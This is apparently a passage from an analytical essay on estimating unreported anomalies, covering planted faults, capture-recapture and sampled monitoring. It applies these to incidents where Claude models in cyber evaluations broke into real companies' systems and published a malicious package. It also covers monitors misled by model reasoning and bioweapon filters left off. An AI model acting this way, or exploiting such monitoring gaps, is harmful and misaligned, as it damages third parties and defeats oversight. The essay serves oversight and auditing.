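The method assumes that staff treat planted faults as they treat real ones. Planted faults are often too obvious, because people can only plant faults they can think of. Suppose staff report 30% of the planted faults but only 10% of the subtler real ones. If they file 30 reports of real anomalies, the method estimates that there were 100, when there were actually 300. A rumour about the exercise would also make the channel look better than it is, because staff would look harder for faults. The channel would look worse than it is if staff guessed that a fault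 was planted and didn't bother to report it.

The organiser can also find out where reports get lost by asking afterwards who saw each fault. If staff noticed 12 faults but reported only six, the eight they missed needed better tests or displays, and the six they noticed but didn't report needed a channel that people were willing to use. She can then trace the six reports and count how many the help desk closed as user error.

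Nobody should plant a wrong dose in a working radiation machine. A hospital could plant it in a training copy instead, or send invented reports to its help desk, which tests the staff who receive them without touching the machine. Managers shouldn't use the results against individuals, or staff will start to see every real anomaly as a trap.

### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking the fish from one catch and counting the marked ones in a second. An organisation can estimate its number of anomalies in a similar way, by counting how many appear in both staff reports and an audit. Suppose an audit finds 60 anomalies, staff reported 40, and 10 appear on both lists.

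1. Staff reported ten of the 60 anomalies that the auditors found, or one in six.
2. If those 60 are typical, staff reported one in six of all anomalies.
3. Their 40 reports are then a sixth of the total, which is 240.

The reporting rate is about 17%. Together, the two lists contain 90 different anomalies, so about 150 are on neither. These estimates depend on an overlap of just ten anomalies, so even allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 29%, and the total number of anomalies from about 140 to 480.

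The calculation also assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that staff are no more likely to have reported the anomalies auditors found than the ones auditors missed. In practice, both groups tend to notice the obvious anomalies. Suppose there are 300 anomalies, 60 of them obvious. Auditors find 30 obvious ones and 30 obscure ones, while staff report 30 obvious ones and 10 obscure ones. About 16 anomalies will then appear on both lists, whereas independent lists would share about 8. The formula gives a total of 150, half the real number, and makes the reporting rate look twice as high as it is. If auditors instead search where staff rarely report, the overlap will be too small and the estimated total too high.

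Matching errors also distort the estimate. If the auditors miss five of the ten matches because staff described the same anomalies differently, the estimated total doubles to 480. If they match reports of different anomalies, the total falls. Entries that aren't anomalies usually inflate the total, since they rarely appear on both lists. Both lists should cover the same system and months.

The formula doesn't count anomalies that can't get onto either list, such as those that leave no log entry and happen when nobody is watching.

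### How much a quiet month proves

An organisation that has estimated its reporting rate can calculate how often a given number of anomalies would produce no reports. If staff report one anomaly in six, each anomaly has a five in six chance of going unreported, so ten anomalies would produce no reports about 16% of the time ((5/6)^10 ≈ 0.16).

| Share of anomalies reported | Chance that ten anomalies produce no report | Anomalies needed to make silence less than 5% likely |
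|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 17% | 16% | 17 |
| 6% | 54% | 49 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The third row is the median from Hazell and Shakir's review, and the last is the recording rate of the trusted system in the invented example near the start. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that a month contained ten anomalies or none. If 17% of anomalies are reported, a month without reports should lower her estimate of the chance of ten from 50% to 14%. If only 1% are reported, she should lower it only to 47%, because a month without reports is then very weak evidence that there were no anomalies.

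These figures are based on the assumption that people decide independently whether to report, but people who work together influence one another. If one team in six reports everything and the others report nothing, the average rate is still 17%. If ten anomalies all reach the same team, there is then an 83% chance that none of them is reported. Estimating the rate separately for each team is worthwhile, especially for teams that never send reports.

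### Searching old transcripts at Anthropic

AI developers record much of what their models do, so they can search the records for anomalies that nobody reported. Anthropic did this after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April.

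In each case, Claude had been asked to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret, and had been told it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding had left the connection open in the environment, which was built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and accessed several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it identified the target as real.

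Nobody had reported any of this. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed. PyPI's automatic security had removed the package after about an hour, but the removal didn't lead anyone back to the test that had caused the trouble. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the environment was sealed, and Anthropic acknowledges that both could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

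The first search missed an incident because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering files for METR, and found a fourth incident in the overlooked transcripts. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems, and the record had gone unread for about seven months.

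Anthropic then ran a much broader search of roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find four out of four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they are a weaker test than planted incidents that the designers had never seen. The first stage could miss harm that left no sign of internet access, and neither stage could find anything in transcripts that Anthropic hadn't kept or included. The office of Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that Anthropic hadn't fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation its first 141,006 runs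 covered. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell how much a clean result rules out.

The search was also limited by severity. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of less serious behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction on data. These cases had little effect on anyone but still count as anomalies, and a search for serious break-ins could easily miss them.

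Claude's own explanations affected how people and monitors judged its behaviour. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it thought their reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and it regretted relying on Claude's stated beliefs. Monitors can evidently discount anomalies much as help desks do. Anthropic tried some new monitors on the known incidents, and those that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

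### Finding a second source

Anthropic's two searches didn't produce independent lists, since the second started from what the first had found. An outside investigator who searched the raw transcripts without seeing Anthropic's list would produce a more independent one. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff, for eight weeks at first. If METR chose its own search terms and recorded its findings before comparing them with Anthropic's, the overlap would help show how many incidents both had missed.

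METR reasoned this way informally when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It noted some mild misbehaviour that the company's tests hadn't caught, and took this as a sign that other undetected behaviours might exist.

A reviewer who reads only the company's own report can't test whether few reports mean few faults. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal document. The reviewers could check its arguments but had no transcripts to search for missing incidents.

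No company's records cover everything its models do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in the institute's own tests. METR (2026) also scanned its evaluations and initially found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. Each organisation that tests a model has separate records of what the model did, so each needs to search its own.

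### Eleven months without filters

A developer can also miss anomalies because the system that should record them is off. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the company's platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

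So the filters sent no alerts, just as they would have if nobody had asked anything dangerous. Anthropic's first risk report, in February, didn't consider these platforms and rated the risk very low, which the company has since changed to low. The Next Web doesn't report how Anthropic first noticed the gap, but it describes the search that followed. Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the users had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clear misuse.

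The search covered the conversations thoroughly, but its result depends on how well Claude recognised danger. Claude read only the users' side of each conversation, so it could have missed an innocent question that drew a dangerous answer. The sample of 30 also leaves some room for error. If there had been real misuse hidden in 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20.

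Those red-teamers had in effect been planting faults for eleven months, producing more than one flagged transcript a day. Anyone who knew that and was watching for alerts from the platform should have found the lack of alerts strange. A simpler safeguard would be to send a known dangerous request through every platform each day and page someone if the filter doesn't respond.

Anthropic concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary that quotes the same report at length, gives another example. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of training data had failed for several generations of models "without anyone noticing".

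Mowshowitz also quotes the company's description of how it monitors its own staff's use of Claude. The monitors cover the most common coding agents extensively, but they sample only 0.2% of some other traffic. If a behaviour occurred 100 times in that traffic, there would be an 82% chance that the sample included none of those occurrences. Checking everything would cost more and produce more false alarms, so a low rate may be sensible for low-risk uses. But at that rate, an absence of alerts is only weak evidence that there are no faults.

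### Answering the people who report

Ignoring reporters is probably the easiest way to lose them. A quarter of Milliken's interviewees had kept quiet because they thought speaking up would achieve nothing. A reporter who hears nothing back can't tell whether the organisation fixed the fault, blamed her or never opened the message, so she has less reason to spend ten minutes on the next report.

Suppose 40 people each report one anomaly a year, and a third of them stop each year because nobody answered. Reports fall to 27 and then to 18, and a manager may think the system has improved when it hasn't changed. No study described here isolates the effect of a reply, so the one-third figure is a guess. An organisation could measure the effect by giving half its reporters a detailed answer and the rest a bare acknowledgement, then comparing how many report again. It would have to exclude urgent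 cases and anyone owed an explanation.

A useful reply includes what investigators checked and found. "We couldn't reproduce this and have kept it on file" is better than a confident "user error" that may be wrong, because the reporter learns from the second answer to doubt herself next time. An organisation can't write to an anonymous reporter, but it can post the outcome where all staff will see it.

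A company with thousands of reports doesn't have time to write a careful reply to each. It can acknowledge them automatically and reserve personal answers for reports that someone investigated. It should still tell people when nobody is going to investigate.

### Rewarding the wrong count

Managers who reward low report counts encourage silence, as Marais and Leveson describe. Rewarding high counts can make real faults harder to find. If every employee must file two reports a month, an office of 100 will produce 200, many of them trivial or duplicated. Reading them at ten minutes each will take about 33 hours a month.

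A count means more beside an estimate of the reporting rate:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies reported | 24 | 6 |
| Share of planted faults reported | 60% | 10% |
| Estimated anomalies | 40 | 60 |

Team A's raw count is four times as high, but the team probably has fewer anomalies. Managers' pay should not depend on the figures in the middle row, because managers could raise them by warning staff of a test or asking for easier faults. Someone outside the team should plant the faults, and the organisation should use the results to repair the reporting channel.

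The law can also reward a company for not looking for incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report AI incidents begin only when a company knows about one. A developer that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose and might have looked safer than Anthropic that summer. Regulators could reduce this advantage by asking every developer what it searched, how many planted incidents the search caught, and what the search left out.
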